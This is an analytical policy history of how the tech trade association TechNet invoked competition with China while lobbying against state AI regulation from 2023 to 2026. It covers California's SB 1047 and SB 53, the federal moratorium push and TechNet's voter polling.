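# TechNet's use of competition with China in its arguments against AI regulation

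## TechNet and the origins of the China argument, to 2023

TechNet is a US trade association that represents technology companies' shared interests to government, both in Washington and in all fifty states. It wants Congress to set one national standard for artificial intelligence (AI) that overrides conflicting state laws, and it cites competition with China as one reason.

The China argument is the claim that the United States should reject a given rule because the rule would help China catch up with or overtake it in AI. It draws on the wider AI race narrative, which treats AI as a contest between the two countries that one of them will win. TechNet invented neither, but its members include companies that compete hard with each other and disagree about China policy, so its wording gives a fair idea of what much of the industry can agree to say in public.

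### Who belongs to TechNet and what it does

TechNet's member companies employ over 5 million people, according to TechNet's *Our Story*. They range from Google and Amazon, whose chief legal officers TechNet listed on its Executive Council in April 2025, to Rover, a website for finding dog walkers. Venture capitalists are also prominent in TechNet. John Doerr, chairman of the investment firm Kleiner Perkins, co-founded TechNet, and in June 2026 TechNet named Mamoon Hamid, a partner at the same firm, chair of the council.

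Several leading AI developers have joined TechNet. In July 2023 Axios named Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Snap as members. OpenAI joined later with Scale AI, which supplies training data, and TechNet then announced Anthropic as a member. According to Axios' *TechNet's new members include chips, AI companies* (2024), in October 2024 TechNet added Cohere, which builds AI models for businesses, ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, and the Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC. The model developers Liquid AI and Runway followed. The chip company Samsung Semiconductor had joined in 2022, and Nvidia was a member in 2025. TechNet's *Member Announcements* page lists companies that join but not those that leave, so some companies on it may no longer be members.

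Membership does not commit a company to TechNet's views. *Public Policy Engagement* (2025), from the chip designer Nvidia, states that belonging to a trade association, or even sitting on its board, does not mean agreeing with it on any issue. TechNet's members disagree about China policy. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for tighter export controls, the federal limits on selling advanced chips and related technology to other countries. Nvidia has called such controls "misguided." TechNet needs wording that both companies can accept, and its 2026 agenda asked the government to "streamline" export controls while addressing national security risks.

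Linda Moore, TechNet's president and chief executive since about 2014, previously worked in the White House, on Capitol Hill and on five presidential campaigns. Association Insight's *TechNet*, a directory entry, puts the association's 2024 revenue at about $15.8 million. Only a small part of its budget goes on federal lobbying, which Revolving Door Project's *Jensen Huang*, a profile of Nvidia's chief executive by a group critical of the industry, puts at $1.97 million for 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, TechNet spent $440,000 and Meta nearly $6 million, according to Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). A federal *Lobbying Report* (2026) filed from TechNet's Washington address that July lists AI, copyright, export controls and energy permitting among its subjects.

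TechNet offers its members a presence in the states that they would struggle to build alone. Its *Benefits of Membership* reports that TechNet worked on 808 bills in 2025, with eight regional directors, and that its position prevailed 87 percent of the time. That is TechNet's own count, and because most state bills die anyway, any group that opposes many of them will have a high success rate. The Revolving Door Project lists some of the bills TechNet opposed, including a Wisconsin bill on chatbot safety and a Rhode Island bill that would have let people sue AI companies for harms.

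TechNet does not oppose every AI law. In October 2025 it gave New Mexico legislators a 32-slide deck, *Supporting Responsible Innovation of Artificial Intelligence*, in which it reported ending up neutral on a broad Texas AI law. It asked the legislators to avoid blanket prohibitions, rely on existing law where they could, and pass privacy laws first. The deck does not mention China or any other rival country.

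### The legal terms

Under preemption, federal law displaces state law on the same subject. In its *2026 Federal Policy Agenda* (2026), TechNet asks Congress for a federal framework that "preempts conflicting state laws" and sets federal safety standards. Congress can override only the state rules that conflict with federal ones, or it can displace all state law on a subject, with or without setting federal rules in its place. The 2025 fight in Congress centered on a moratorium, a fixed period in which states may not pass or enforce certain AI laws.

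The industry uses "patchwork" to describe AI laws that differ from state to state. It objects to the cost of complying with many laws at once, even if each is tolerable alone. In its March 2026 agenda, TechNet counts over 1,200 AI-related state bills in 2025 and over 1,700 already in 2026. Far fewer became law. In its *Artificial Intelligence* principles, TechNet also urges policymakers to coordinate AI rules globally where differences between countries could harm "U.S. AI leadership."

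A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Laws usually identify these models by the amount of computing used to train them or by the cost of training, as did California's 2024 safety bill, SB 1047. Rules on frontier models directly bind few companies, because few can afford to train one, and several of the companies that can have joined TechNet.

### The steps of the China argument

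People who make the China argument seldom spell it out. Written in full, it has five premises and a conclusion:

1. The United States and China compete in AI, and the gap between them is small. In its 2026 agenda TechNet wrote that foreign adversaries, "including China," are determined to outpace the country, and cited a figure of 47 percent for China's share of the world's top AI researchers.
2. The lead matters for security and prosperity. TechNet credits American technology with powering the economy and securing the nation.
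3. The rule would slow American developers appreciably. Some extra paperwork is not enough; the delay has to be large enough to change who leads.
4. China would bear no equal burden, because Chinese developers face no comparable rule at home and the American one does not reach them.
5. The loss to the United States outweighs whatever good the rule would do.
6. So the United States should reject the rule.

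The claims that the race is close and that leading it matters are true or false regardless of the bill under discussion. The claims about delay, China's burden, and the balance of costs and benefits have to be made again for each bill, based on what it requires. A speaker who makes only the first two claims gives lawmakers a reason to care about AI policy, but not yet a reason to vote against a particular bill.

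Much the same general claims about China can also support calls for more regulation. Amodei has warned that China could overtake the United States "economically and militarily" if it builds powerful AI first, and he concludes that Washington should restrict chip sales more tightly.

### Where the technology industry first used it

American fears of losing an AI race date from 2017, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical history of the narrative. That year China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published its New Generation AI Development Plan, which aimed to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. American defense and technology circles noticed at once. The consultancy Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS published a sponsored article in *The Atlantic* that described the AI race as at least as consequential as the space race.

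Technology companies soon turned the point against regulation. In 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, testified before the Senate after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He described Chinese technology companies as "a real strategic and competitive threat." He argued that if the United States restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors" who work under different rules. His testimony already contained most of the China argument. The hearing was about social media and personal data, but facial recognition is an AI technology, so the industry was applying the argument to AI some years before ChatGPT.

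Others used the same rivalry to argue for a larger government role. Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the full range of human abilities). He said OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, warned that China's progress "should concern all Americans." It recommended a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter export controls on chip-making equipment. The Biden administration imposed broad export controls on chips in October 2022.

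Transformer's article is based largely on a forthcoming paper by the article's author and several colleagues. Transformer discloses that its main funder also funded think tanks that helped shape the Biden policy. The speeches and dates are public record. The author interprets companies' use of the race narrative as an attempt to head off oversight, though Transformer acknowledges that some of the people who tell this story believe it.

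By mid-2023, opponents of AI safety rules were citing competition with China as a reason to reject them. In a June essay opposing such rules, the investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese "global dominance" the single greatest risk of AI. TechNet began discussing China the same month but made a milder argument.

### What TechNet said in 2023

On June 21, 2023, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, presented his SAFE Innovation Framework, a nonbinding outline of aims for future AI legislation. Near the top of her response for TechNet, Moore said that "China is striving to win the AI battle," so America must lead in developing and deploying the technology. She then gave Schumer "tremendous credit" for policies such as the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes American chip-making, and called his framework "a thoughtful approach to regulating AI." She asked for a role in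 drafting the rules, which she said lawmakers should write with experts and aim at "specific known consumer harms," without stifling innovation or the country's ability to lead.

In the autumn the Senate held its AI Insight Forums, a series of meetings where senators heard from invited experts and executives. Doerr and Steve Case, both members of TechNet's Executive Council, spoke at one of them. In a TechNet statement issued before that session, Moore described a "race to win the next era of innovation" and said that "China and other competitors" were striving to win it. She said America had to lead, and "that means developing regulations in collaboration with experts" to address the genuine risks of AI. Moore was using the race as a reason to regulate, provided that experts helped write the regulations.

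Between the two statements, on July 24, 2023, TechNet announced a publicity campaign called "AI for America," with a budget of $25 million, well over its entire revenue for 2024. The campaign opened the next day with an event in a Senate office building, where the speakers included Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and a research director from Google DeepMind. Moore complained that too much of the recent conversation had been about "hypotheticals," and pointed to uses such as weather prediction and early cancer detection. Axios interpreted the campaign as an attempt by companies to ward off onerous laws by persuading people that AI "isn't all scary."

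Neither of the campaign's two launch announcements mentions China. In July Moore said only that "other countries" were investing rapidly and that America must lead. When the first television advertisement ran in Washington late in the year, TechNet wrote of strengthening "our global competitiveness." It used the same phrase to describe its new federal AI policy framework, which also covered personal data, unintended bias and worker training. So in these four texts, TechNet named China when addressing senators about legislation but not when promoting AI to the public. Four texts are too few to prove that this was a strategy. They do show that "global competitiveness" was a standing phrase at TechNet, which it could use with or without a particular competitor in mind, so it would be a mistake to assume that the phrase always refers to China.

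Compared with the six steps, the June and autumn statements make only the general claims that China is competing hard and that American leadership matters. Moore did not say that Schumer's framework would slow American developers, or that China would escape a similar burden. She could hardly have done so, since the framework imposed no measurable duties. She came closest when she said that rules must not stifle America's ability to lead, which gave her a reason to reject any later bill that failed that test.

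TechNet had reasons to praise Schumer's plans for AI rules in 2023 whether or not it favored regulation. Schumer led the Senate, had helped pass a chip law that TechNet supported, and was, with his colleagues, inviting members of its Executive Council to speak. He had federal rules in mind, as TechNet prefers, and they had not yet been written, so praising them did not commit TechNet to any specific obligations. This explanation fits the record about as well as the view that TechNet was friendly to AI regulation in 2023 and later changed its mind. TechNet did back some concrete measures that year, such as urging the Federal Election Commission to use its existing powers against deliberately deceptive AI-generated campaign messages. A better test of its position would be a bill with real obligations for companies that train frontier models, and the first big one came from California early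 in 2024.

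## The fight over California's SB 1047, 2024

SB 1047 would have required companies training the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophe. Its author was Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco. TechNet opposed the bill from March 2024 until Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September, and signed at least three coalition letters against it. None of the three mentions China. Some other opponents did, above all the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

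### What the bill would have required

By June the bill covered any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, at a computing cost of over $100 million. Anyone who further trained such a model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations would also have counted as a developer. The June analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), described these models as so advanced that they were "not yet known to exist."

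SB 1047 would have required developers, before training a covered model, to secure it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol with specific tests. Before releasing the model, they had to assess whether it could cause "critical harm," such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and they could not release it if an unreasonable risk remained. The bill also required developers to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours and, from 2028, pass an outside audit. The attorney general could seek a fine of up to 10 percent of the model's development cost, excluding labor, and up to 30 percent for later violations. Cloud companies had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

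Wiener changed the bill several times. The March version had no cost threshold and also covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations. It required developers to make a "positive safety determination" before training began. In April Wiener turned this into an optional exemption for models that developers could show to be safe, and in June the Assembly committee removed the exemption. The amendments of August 15 dropped a planned regulator, the Frontier Model Division, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The final text required developers to take "reasonable care" and reduced a planned public computing cluster to a feasibility study.

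### What TechNet signed

The California Chamber of Commerce, or CalChamber, led the business coalition against the bill. On March 26, 2024, its lobbyist Ronak Daylami wrote to the Senate Judiciary Committee on behalf of eight organizations. One was TechNet, with its lobbyist Dylan Hoffman as the named contact. Another was the Computer and Communications Industry Association, and CCIA (2024) has published the letter. The coalition made these objections, in this order:

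1. The federal government was already dealing with AI safety, and a state law would add confusion to an "already-fragmenting" set of rules.
2. The bill regulated the technology itself instead of its high-risk uses, and its definitions were vague. The computing threshold would be out of date within a year, and it measured a model's size, which is a poor guide to its danger.
3. Developers had to determine that a model was safe before training it, but could test it only by training it.
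4. Developers would be liable for other people's misuse. This would deter them from releasing open-source models, which anyone can download and modify.
5. The rules on reporting incidents and on cloud customers were unclear or intrusive, and the new state regulator's remit was too broad.
6. The penalties, which included deletion of the model and possible perjury charges, were too harsh.
7. The problem needed a federal solution. A "patchwork" of state laws would undermine work already under way at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and encourage developers to move to other states.

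The third objection was a good one. In its June analysis, the Assembly committee quoted CalChamber on the point and agreed that asking for an assessment of a model "before it exists" was confusing.

The signers did not mention China in the letter. They came closest when they warned that the bill would stop businesses developing AI that could protect Californians from "dangerous models developed in territories beyond California's control." They also called the bill more far-reaching than "the laws of any other countries," but they used this comparison only to show that the bill was extreme, not to argue that foreign rivals would carry a lighter burden.

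TechNet signed a second coalition letter on May 8, published by the Software and Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024). The coalition repeated most of its March text and added two international points, still without naming China. It warned of "catastrophic implications" for US leadership in cloud computing if the customer rules did not match federal ones, and it predicted that investment would go to technology hubs "both inside and outside the U.S."

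At the Assembly committee's hearing on June 18, Hoffman said only that he was there on behalf of TechNet, "respectfully opposed," according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024). The committee let each side call two main witnesses and asked everyone else for just a name, affiliation and position. Daylami, one of the two opposition witnesses, attacked the bill's thresholds, liability and shutdown rules. Neither she nor the other witness, from a small weather-forecasting company, mentioned China in their opening testimony.

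The coalition's wording became sharper once the bill was close to passing. On September 6, TechNet and 13 other groups asked Newsom for a veto. They wrote that the bill "opens the door for other countries to dominate the future of AI" and that these countries "may not play by the same rules" (CalChamber, 2024). CalChamber had already used both phrases in its *Floor Alert* (2024) to Assembly members two weeks earlier. Many readers in 2024 would have thought of China, and the passage contains two steps of the China argument: that the bill would slow American developers and that their rivals would not face an equal burden.

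The coalition did not explain how California's loss would cause the United States to fall behind a foreign rival. The "competitive advantage" it wanted to protect was California's position as the home of leading AI companies. If those companies moved to Texas, California would lose jobs and tax revenue, but the United States would not fall behind other countries. The bill would help a foreign rival only if it slowed American AI development as a whole or pushed it abroad, and the coalition did not estimate either effect.

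Daylami signed all three letters, so they are better evidence of what TechNet was willing to endorse than of what it would have written alone. Consumer Watchdog's *Newsom Touts Regulating Tech While Vetoing Bills Actually Regulating It*, a critical account, lists four California bills besides SB 1047 that TechNet opposed in the same period.

### Which opponents named China

Jaikumar Ramaswamy, the chief legal officer of Andreessen Horowitz, made the China argument most fully, in an August 2 letter to Wiener (Andreessen Horowitz, 2024). He wrote that Chinese companies in particular were "rapidly catching up to the most advanced American AI models," citing a *New York Times* article from the previous week headlined "China Is Closing the A.I. Gap With the United States." He argued that because AI mattered so much to America's growth and security, this was "the worst time to be introducing unproven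 and arbitrary burdens."

Ramaswamy also warned that California could lose developers to other states and countries, "including China." His evidence for this was weaker because none of his examples involved a developer moving to China. He cited Tesla and HP moving their headquarters to Texas, Apple building a campus in North Carolina, and Apple and Meta withholding AI products from the European Union.

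Andreessen Horowitz also funded a website, stopsb1047.com, which urged Californians to contact their Assembly members. Transformer quotes the site as warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI."

Two Democratic members of Congress from California raised competition with China more cautiously. In a letter to the Assembly's speaker on August 19, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote that the United States led China in AI but that the lead was "by no means guaranteed," so lawmakers had to take great care not to damage innovation. Most of the letter covered other issues, such as the immature science of AI safety testing and the harm they expected to open-source developers. They acknowledged that the August amendments had improved the bill but still thought the federal government should handle the subject.

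Another coalition, which included the trade association NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress but not TechNet, used Europe as its main foreign example. NetChoice (2024) and its co-signers told Newsom that California "should not follow Europe's tech-skeptical lead" and that some of the bill's mandates went beyond the EU's AI Act. This warning about Europe supports the claim that regulation slows companies down, but it has no bearing on whether China would benefit.

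Other groups spoke of American leadership without naming a rival. The National Venture Capital Association said in a letter of August 6 that the bill could "undermine America's global leadership in AI" and encourage startups to move to "other states or nations." Part of the criticism in NVCA (2024) applied to an old version of the bill, since the letter quoted a certification standard from the March text that had been removed by June. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in its *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024), feared that the bill would "stifle positive U.S. advancements" and focused on small businesses and open-source models. SIIA and the Consumer Technology Association (SIIA and CTA, 2024) went further, telling Newsom that the bill would "weaken U.S. national security" and direct users to "less safe foreign models," without saying whose.

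TechNet had mentioned China to senators the year before, but its California coalition did not, even when it asked the governor to veto SB 1047. This may be because a governor is responsible for the state's jobs and tax revenue. The coalition wrote at length about both in its letters.

### How Wiener and his allies replied

At the June hearing, Wiener called the claim that the bill would hold back innovation "utterly untrue." He said that the large AI companies had already promised, in Washington and at a recent summit in South Korea, to run the kind of safety tests the bill required. He stressed that developers would not need a license or the government's permission to release a model. The committee's analysis similarly called the requirements "not onerous."

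This reply challenges the claim that the rule would slow American developers much. If they already test their models, requiring them to do so adds little time. The reply is less effective against the opponents' complaint about liability, because a company that breaks a voluntary promise does not face a fine of 10 percent of its development costs.

Wiener responded to the concern about startups at a town hall, where he said the bill covered only the "absolute largest models," according to Transformer's report *Wiener*. He also cited TechNet's opposition there as evidence that big technology companies had not been "cheerleading" for the bill. The weather-forecasting witness conceded that the bill would not cover his company's model, but he feared indirect effects, such as losing access to a larger model that his company had built on.

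Wiener also dismissed the idea that companies would leave. In a July 1 letter quoted by Andreessen Horowitz, he wrote that San Francisco had come "roaring back" and that Silicon Valley's importance was "not going to change." When OpenAI raised the same concern in August, he dismissed it again, according to a summary in Longterm Wiki's *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047*.

Wiener had asserted that the bill would reach developers outside California. Ramaswamy replied that state laws generally stop at the state line, so a developer could escape the bill by moving. If Wiener was right, companies had little reason to leave, and a Chinese developer offering a covered model in California would presumably have owed the same duties, although the state would have struggled to enforce them in China.

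Ari Kagan of Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's sponsors, used the race between companies as an argument for the bill. He told the committee that relying on voluntary commitments would "punish responsible actors who would lag behind in a race," whereas a law would bind all companies equally. This argument works for companies under the same law, but it does not answer concerns about competitors outside it.

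Supporters also had to explain why California should act before Congress. Wiener told Axios in *California's AI safety squeeze* (2024) that federal standards would often be ideal but that he was "not confident that Congress will act on AI regulation." In *Setting the Record Straight*, Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a youth group that also sponsored the bill, told the House Democrats who opposed it that it was surprising to see members of a gridlocked Congress obstruct a state.

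### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. He objected that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them (Fortune, 2024). He wanted rules aimed at AI that companies deploy in high-risk settings, or use to make critical decisions or handle sensitive data. In a passage quoted by 9to5Mac, he warned that smaller, specialized models might be "equally or even more dangerous" than the ones the bill covered, and that the bill might curtail innovation. He also wanted the rules to be based more firmly on evidence. His stated reasons did not include competition with China.

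Several of these reasons match objections in the letters that TechNet signed, particularly that the bill judged a model's danger by its size and ignored how people use it. That does not prove that the letters persuaded Newsom, since many other opponents said the same. He also rejected the coalition's main claim, that the federal government should handle the issue. Crowell & Moring's *Gov. Newsom Vetoes AI Bill but Leaves the Door Open* quotes him as writing that a "California-only approach may well be warranted." He then appointed a group of experts to advise on a replacement.

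### TechNet and SB 53, 2025

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, drew on the experts' report and placed much lighter requirements on developers. Companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents within 15 days. A violation can cost them up to $1 million. Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto. According to Morrison Foerster (2025), he spoke at the time of keeping America at the forefront of technology.

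TechNet, CalChamber and CCIA jointly took the position "oppose unless amended." Anthropic, which TechNet has announced as a member, supported the bill. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection printed much of the three associations' letter in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The associations thanked Wiener for earlier amendments and asked for a 60-day period to correct violations, lighter penalties, better protection for trade secrets, and clearer limits on a developer's responsibility for models that others had modified. They also warned that "foreign adversaries" might steal the confidential risk summaries that companies would have to send to the state.

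This time TechNet and its partners named a Chinese company. They objected to the revenue threshold because small firms can also build powerful and risky models, "as demonstrated by the Chinese company DeepSeek," which had released a highly capable model that January. The phrase comes from the report of Newsom's experts, which the associations went on to quote. The associations used the example to argue that the law should depend on a model's risk rather than its developer's size, a change that could have brought more companies under the law. They did not cite it as proof that China was catching up and that California should therefore hold back.

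## The campaign to override state AI laws, 2025 and 2026

While California was working on SB 53, TechNet was asking the federal government to stop states from regulating the development of frontier models. It asked for a moratorium in March 2025. Congress came close to passing one that summer, and President Trump signed an order against state AI laws in December. TechNet named China several times during this period, but usually to support a different request.

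### Chip exports, January 2025

TechNet's most specific argument about China in 2025 and 2026 was against a federal rule, the "AI diffusion" rule that the outgoing Biden administration issued in January 2025. The rule capped the number of advanced chips that companies could sell to individual countries. In a TechNet statement, Moore said she shared the aim of keeping critical technology from adversaries, but warned that the caps could alienate trading partners and drive emerging economies to buy advanced chips "from countries like China."

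Moore argued that the rule would benefit Chinese chipmakers, because a country that reached its cap would look for another supplier and the cap would not bind them. Her argument depends on those chipmakers being able to supply comparable chips in large numbers, but she did not say whether they could. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May, before companies had to comply with it.

### The AI Action Plan filing, March 2025

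On March 11, TechNet (2025) sent the National Science Foundation 11 pages of advice for Trump's planned AI Action Plan. Near the start, it warned that competitors and adversaries were "working quickly to overtake our lead." It cited China's goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, a new Chinese investment fund, and the Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba, which reached the top of "open LLM leaderboards" at the end of 2024.

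TechNet took Qwen's rank from a leaderboard, run by the company Hugging Face, that included only models anyone can download. It left out the best models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, so Qwen's rank showed that China was strong in open models, not that it had caught up overall. TechNet did not mention DeepSeek, whose January release had alarmed Washington far more.

TechNet also used China to argue for three other requests, each of which would have the government spend or do more. It asked for more federal research money because "nations like China" were trying to outcompete America. It also asked for better science and technology education, citing a House committee's finding that China produced up to five times as many graduates in these fields. Finally, it asked the government to help AI companies protect their models, since "China and other adversaries" would have growing reasons to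 steal or sabotage them.

TechNet did not mention China in its section on preempting state law. It argued there that state legislators had introduced nearly 700 AI bills in 2024, with different definitions and disclosure rules, and that the resulting patchwork burdened businesses and confused consumers. It asked for a moratorium on state laws "related specifically to the development of frontier AI models" until the country had national standards. Under its proposal, states could still address high-risk consumer uses that no existing rule covered.

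TechNet did, however, indirectly connect its case for preemption to China. After its opening passage on China, it wrote that government and industry had to keep America in the lead, and it offered all its recommendations "to achieve that end." A reader could fairly conclude that state laws were helping China catch up, but TechNet did not say so or estimate how much the patchwork of state laws slowed anyone down.

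OpenAI, a TechNet member, argued that state AI laws could benefit China. It answered the same government request two days after TechNet, in a filing that by one count mentions China over 30 times, compared with six in TechNet's. Both filings proposed a voluntary partnership between the federal government and the private sector that would include relief from state laws. TechNet's reason was that restrictive state rules "bog down innovation." OpenAI wrote that its plan would neutralize the "potential PRC [People's Republic of China] benefit" from American companies having to comply with burdensome state laws. It also used China to defend training on copyrighted material, warning that the race would effectively be over if Chinese developers could use such data freely and American ones could not.

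### The moratorium in Congress, summer 2025

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. According to Carnegie Endowment (2025), the House text barred states from regulating "AI models, systems, or automated decision systems," except through general laws not focused on AI or laws meant to spread its use. The bill included no national standards and went well beyond TechNet's March request, which covered only the development of frontier models and would have lapsed once such standards were in place.

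Senate Republicans then limited the moratorium to states that accepted a share of $500 million for AI infrastructure. Those states would have to stop enforcing certain AI restrictions for ten years. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Investing in AI and Beating China in the AI Race*, a fact sheet on the proposal, warned that unless Congress acted soon, America was "at serious risk of ceding its dominance" to China.

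TechNet published its own fact sheet on the "pause" in June and did not mention China in it. TechNet disputed three claims that it called "fictions". To the claim that the pause would stop states protecting children online, it replied that consumer protection laws would remain in force. To the claim that the pause would mainly help big technology companies, it replied that small companies would gain most because they could least afford to comply with 50 sets of rules. To the claim that Americans preferred a patchwork of state laws, it replied that 76 percent of voters wanted a single national standard.

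The reply about children was only partly right. The House text exempted general laws but not ones aimed at AI, so an ordinary child safety law would have survived, but one written specifically for AI chatbots probably would not have. TechNet also kept describing the measure as a pause on "state AI development laws," although the House version covered AI systems in use as well.

The fact sheet linked to further analysis by Moore, probably an article that TechNet published under her name that month. In it, Moore argued that a moratorium would give Congress time to write a national framework. She named China once, writing that 70 percent of voters were "concerned that China could surpass the United States in AI development." In the next sentence, she wrote that two-thirds believed conflicting state laws would slow progress and "hurt our global edge." Together, these sentences use competition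 with China as an argument against state laws, but Moore attributed both claims to voters and gave no other evidence for them.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce was more direct, naming China in its own argument for the moratorium despite its wide membership. Citing the *Wall Street Journal*, Chamber executive Neil Bradley wrote on June 30 that "adversaries like China are already showing signs of taking the lead." Bradley (2025) concluded that the country needed a unified approach instead of a "confusing jumble" of state rules.

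At the end of June, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the moratorium's main sponsor, agreed on a five-year version with Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who had opposed the moratorium. TechNet applauded the agreement as a chance for Congress to write a national framework, again without mentioning China. Blackburn withdrew her support within about a day. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill, and the final law did not change the states' powers over AI.

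### What TechNet asked voters

Moore's figures came from a survey of 2,065 registered voters that the polling firm Morning Consult carried out for TechNet on June 3 and 4. TechNet's *National AI Attitudes Survey* (2025) includes the full questions. In one, Morning Consult told respondents that states had considered over 1,000 AI bills that year and asked how concerned they were that "this fragmented system of AI laws" would make it harder to "beat adversaries like China." The question connected state laws to China more explicitly than TechNet's March filing did.

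Of those surveyed, 28 percent were very concerned and 39 percent somewhat concerned. TechNet's press release, *New Poll*, reported that 67 percent "think" a patchwork will make it harder for the United States to keep up. But someone can be somewhat concerned about a possibility without believing that it will happen. The question also assumed that the laws were a fragmented system, and most voters have no way of knowing how state laws affect a race between AI developers. The poll is evidence that the China argument appeals to voters, which is useful to a lobbyist, but not that the argument is correct.

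TechNet asked voters to choose between a single national policy and "50 individual states mandating their own," and 71 percent chose the national policy. The figure rose to 76 percent when TechNet asked again after several more questions about startups, China and the burden of state laws. Neither question offered the choice before Congress, which was to block state laws before any national policy existed. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* reported that voters of both parties opposed the ban on state laws. Common Sense Media, an advocacy group for children, was campaigning against the ban, so each poll's result supported its sponsor's position. Both results could be accurate, since a voter may want one national law and still object to losing state laws before it passes.

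TechNet repeated the survey on November 22–24. Its *National Tracking Poll* (2025) reports that 67 percent were again concerned when asked about state laws and China, and 69 percent were concerned that adversaries like China could be winning. TechNet's June press release had put voters' fear of China near the top. The November release, *Large Bipartisan Majority of Americans Want a Single National AI Development Policy*, left China out and instead reported that almost 70 percent worried about "other countries" moving faster. The reason for the change is unclear, but it was not a shift in public opinion, because the answers had barely changed since June.

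### From the October filing to the executive order

TechNet had already written a longer document that autumn without naming China. On October 27, it sent the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy *Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 16 pages on rules that hold back AI. TechNet wrote that "the global race to lead in AI is underway" and closed with the hope that America would win it, but the only foreign law it criticized by name was the EU's AI Act, for its "rigid classification system."

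TechNet repeated its request for a moratorium on state frontier model laws almost word for word, but its supporting argument had changed slightly since March. It now called the patchwork of state laws "a significant barrier to America's AI leadership" and gave the example that states were defining terms such as "high-risk AI" differently, so a company with one national product needed several compliance programs. The example supports the claim that state laws cost money, but TechNet did not say how such costs would delay the training of a frontier model or which country would benefit.

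The White House had asked about obstacles in federal rules, and TechNet's answer was mostly about subjects such as truck drivers' rest periods, medical software and government purchasing. Rivalry with China has little bearing on rules like the one requiring driverless trucks to put out warning triangles. China was a more natural subject for the March request, which was about a national strategy.

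Supporters of preemption tried Congress again in November. In *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (2025), Nicole Alvarez of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, reported that House Republican leaders were considering adding it to the annual defense bill and that Trump promoted the idea the next day. Alvarez called this a second attempt at what Congress had rejected in July. Within a week, TechNet carried out its second survey. *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025), on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, listed the motives for the push as "conservative ideology, cash, and China."

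After Congress left preemption out of the defense bill, Trump signed an executive order on December 11 directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening some states with the loss of federal broadband money. A president cannot cancel state laws by order, so they remained in place. TechNet called the order "an important step" and said Congress still had to act. Moore complained of a "maze of conflicting and unworkable requirements" in more than 1,000 state bills but did not mention China.

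### China in the industry's advertising

Others in the industry used China much more prominently in their advertising. The day after attending Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, ran a full-page advertisement in the *Washington Post* telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War." According to Transformer, the advertisement linked to a letter warning of China's surging AI capabilities, with a five-point plan for winning. TechNet had earlier announced Scale AI as a member, but the advertisement was Scale AI's own.

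The American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Facebook helped to fund, has argued for years that regulating American technology companies would strengthen China. Leading the Future, a political fundraising group, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It promised to oppose policies that would help China gain an advantage in AI. Its sister organization, Build American AI, announced a $10 million campaign that November for a national framework in place of state laws.

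These groups answer to a few donors and address voters or a president. TechNet represents about 100 companies that disagree about China policy, and it lobbies legislators of both parties. These differences may explain some of its caution, although the U.S. Chamber of Commerce has an even wider membership and was less cautious.

### The push for a federal framework, 2026

In March 2026, TechNet's members visited Congress for their annual lobby day with an agenda that named China. Beside its request for a framework to preempt state laws, TechNet printed a column of statistics that included the number of state AI bills. A few lines below that number, the column listed more than 38,000 generative AI patents filed by China over about a decade, compared with just over 6,000 for the United States. Patent counts are a poor measure of who has the best models, because companies differ in how much they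 patent and many patents are worth little. As in its filing a year earlier, TechNet put China and state laws near each other but did not argue that the laws would help China.

That same week the White House published its own framework for AI legislation, and TechNet welcomed it. Moore asked Congress to concentrate on high-risk uses and national security, have NIST develop standards, and avoid a patchwork. She said the decisions made now would determine whether the United States led or risked "falling behind our competitors." She had used similar general terms in most of her statements since the one on chip exports:

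| Date | Subject of the statement | How Moore described competition |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | TechNet on the AI summit in Paris | "American companies are leading the way" |
| June 2025 | TechNet on the Cruz-Blackburn agreement | "America leads the world" |
| September 2025 | TechNet on Cruz's AI framework | "America's AI dominance" |
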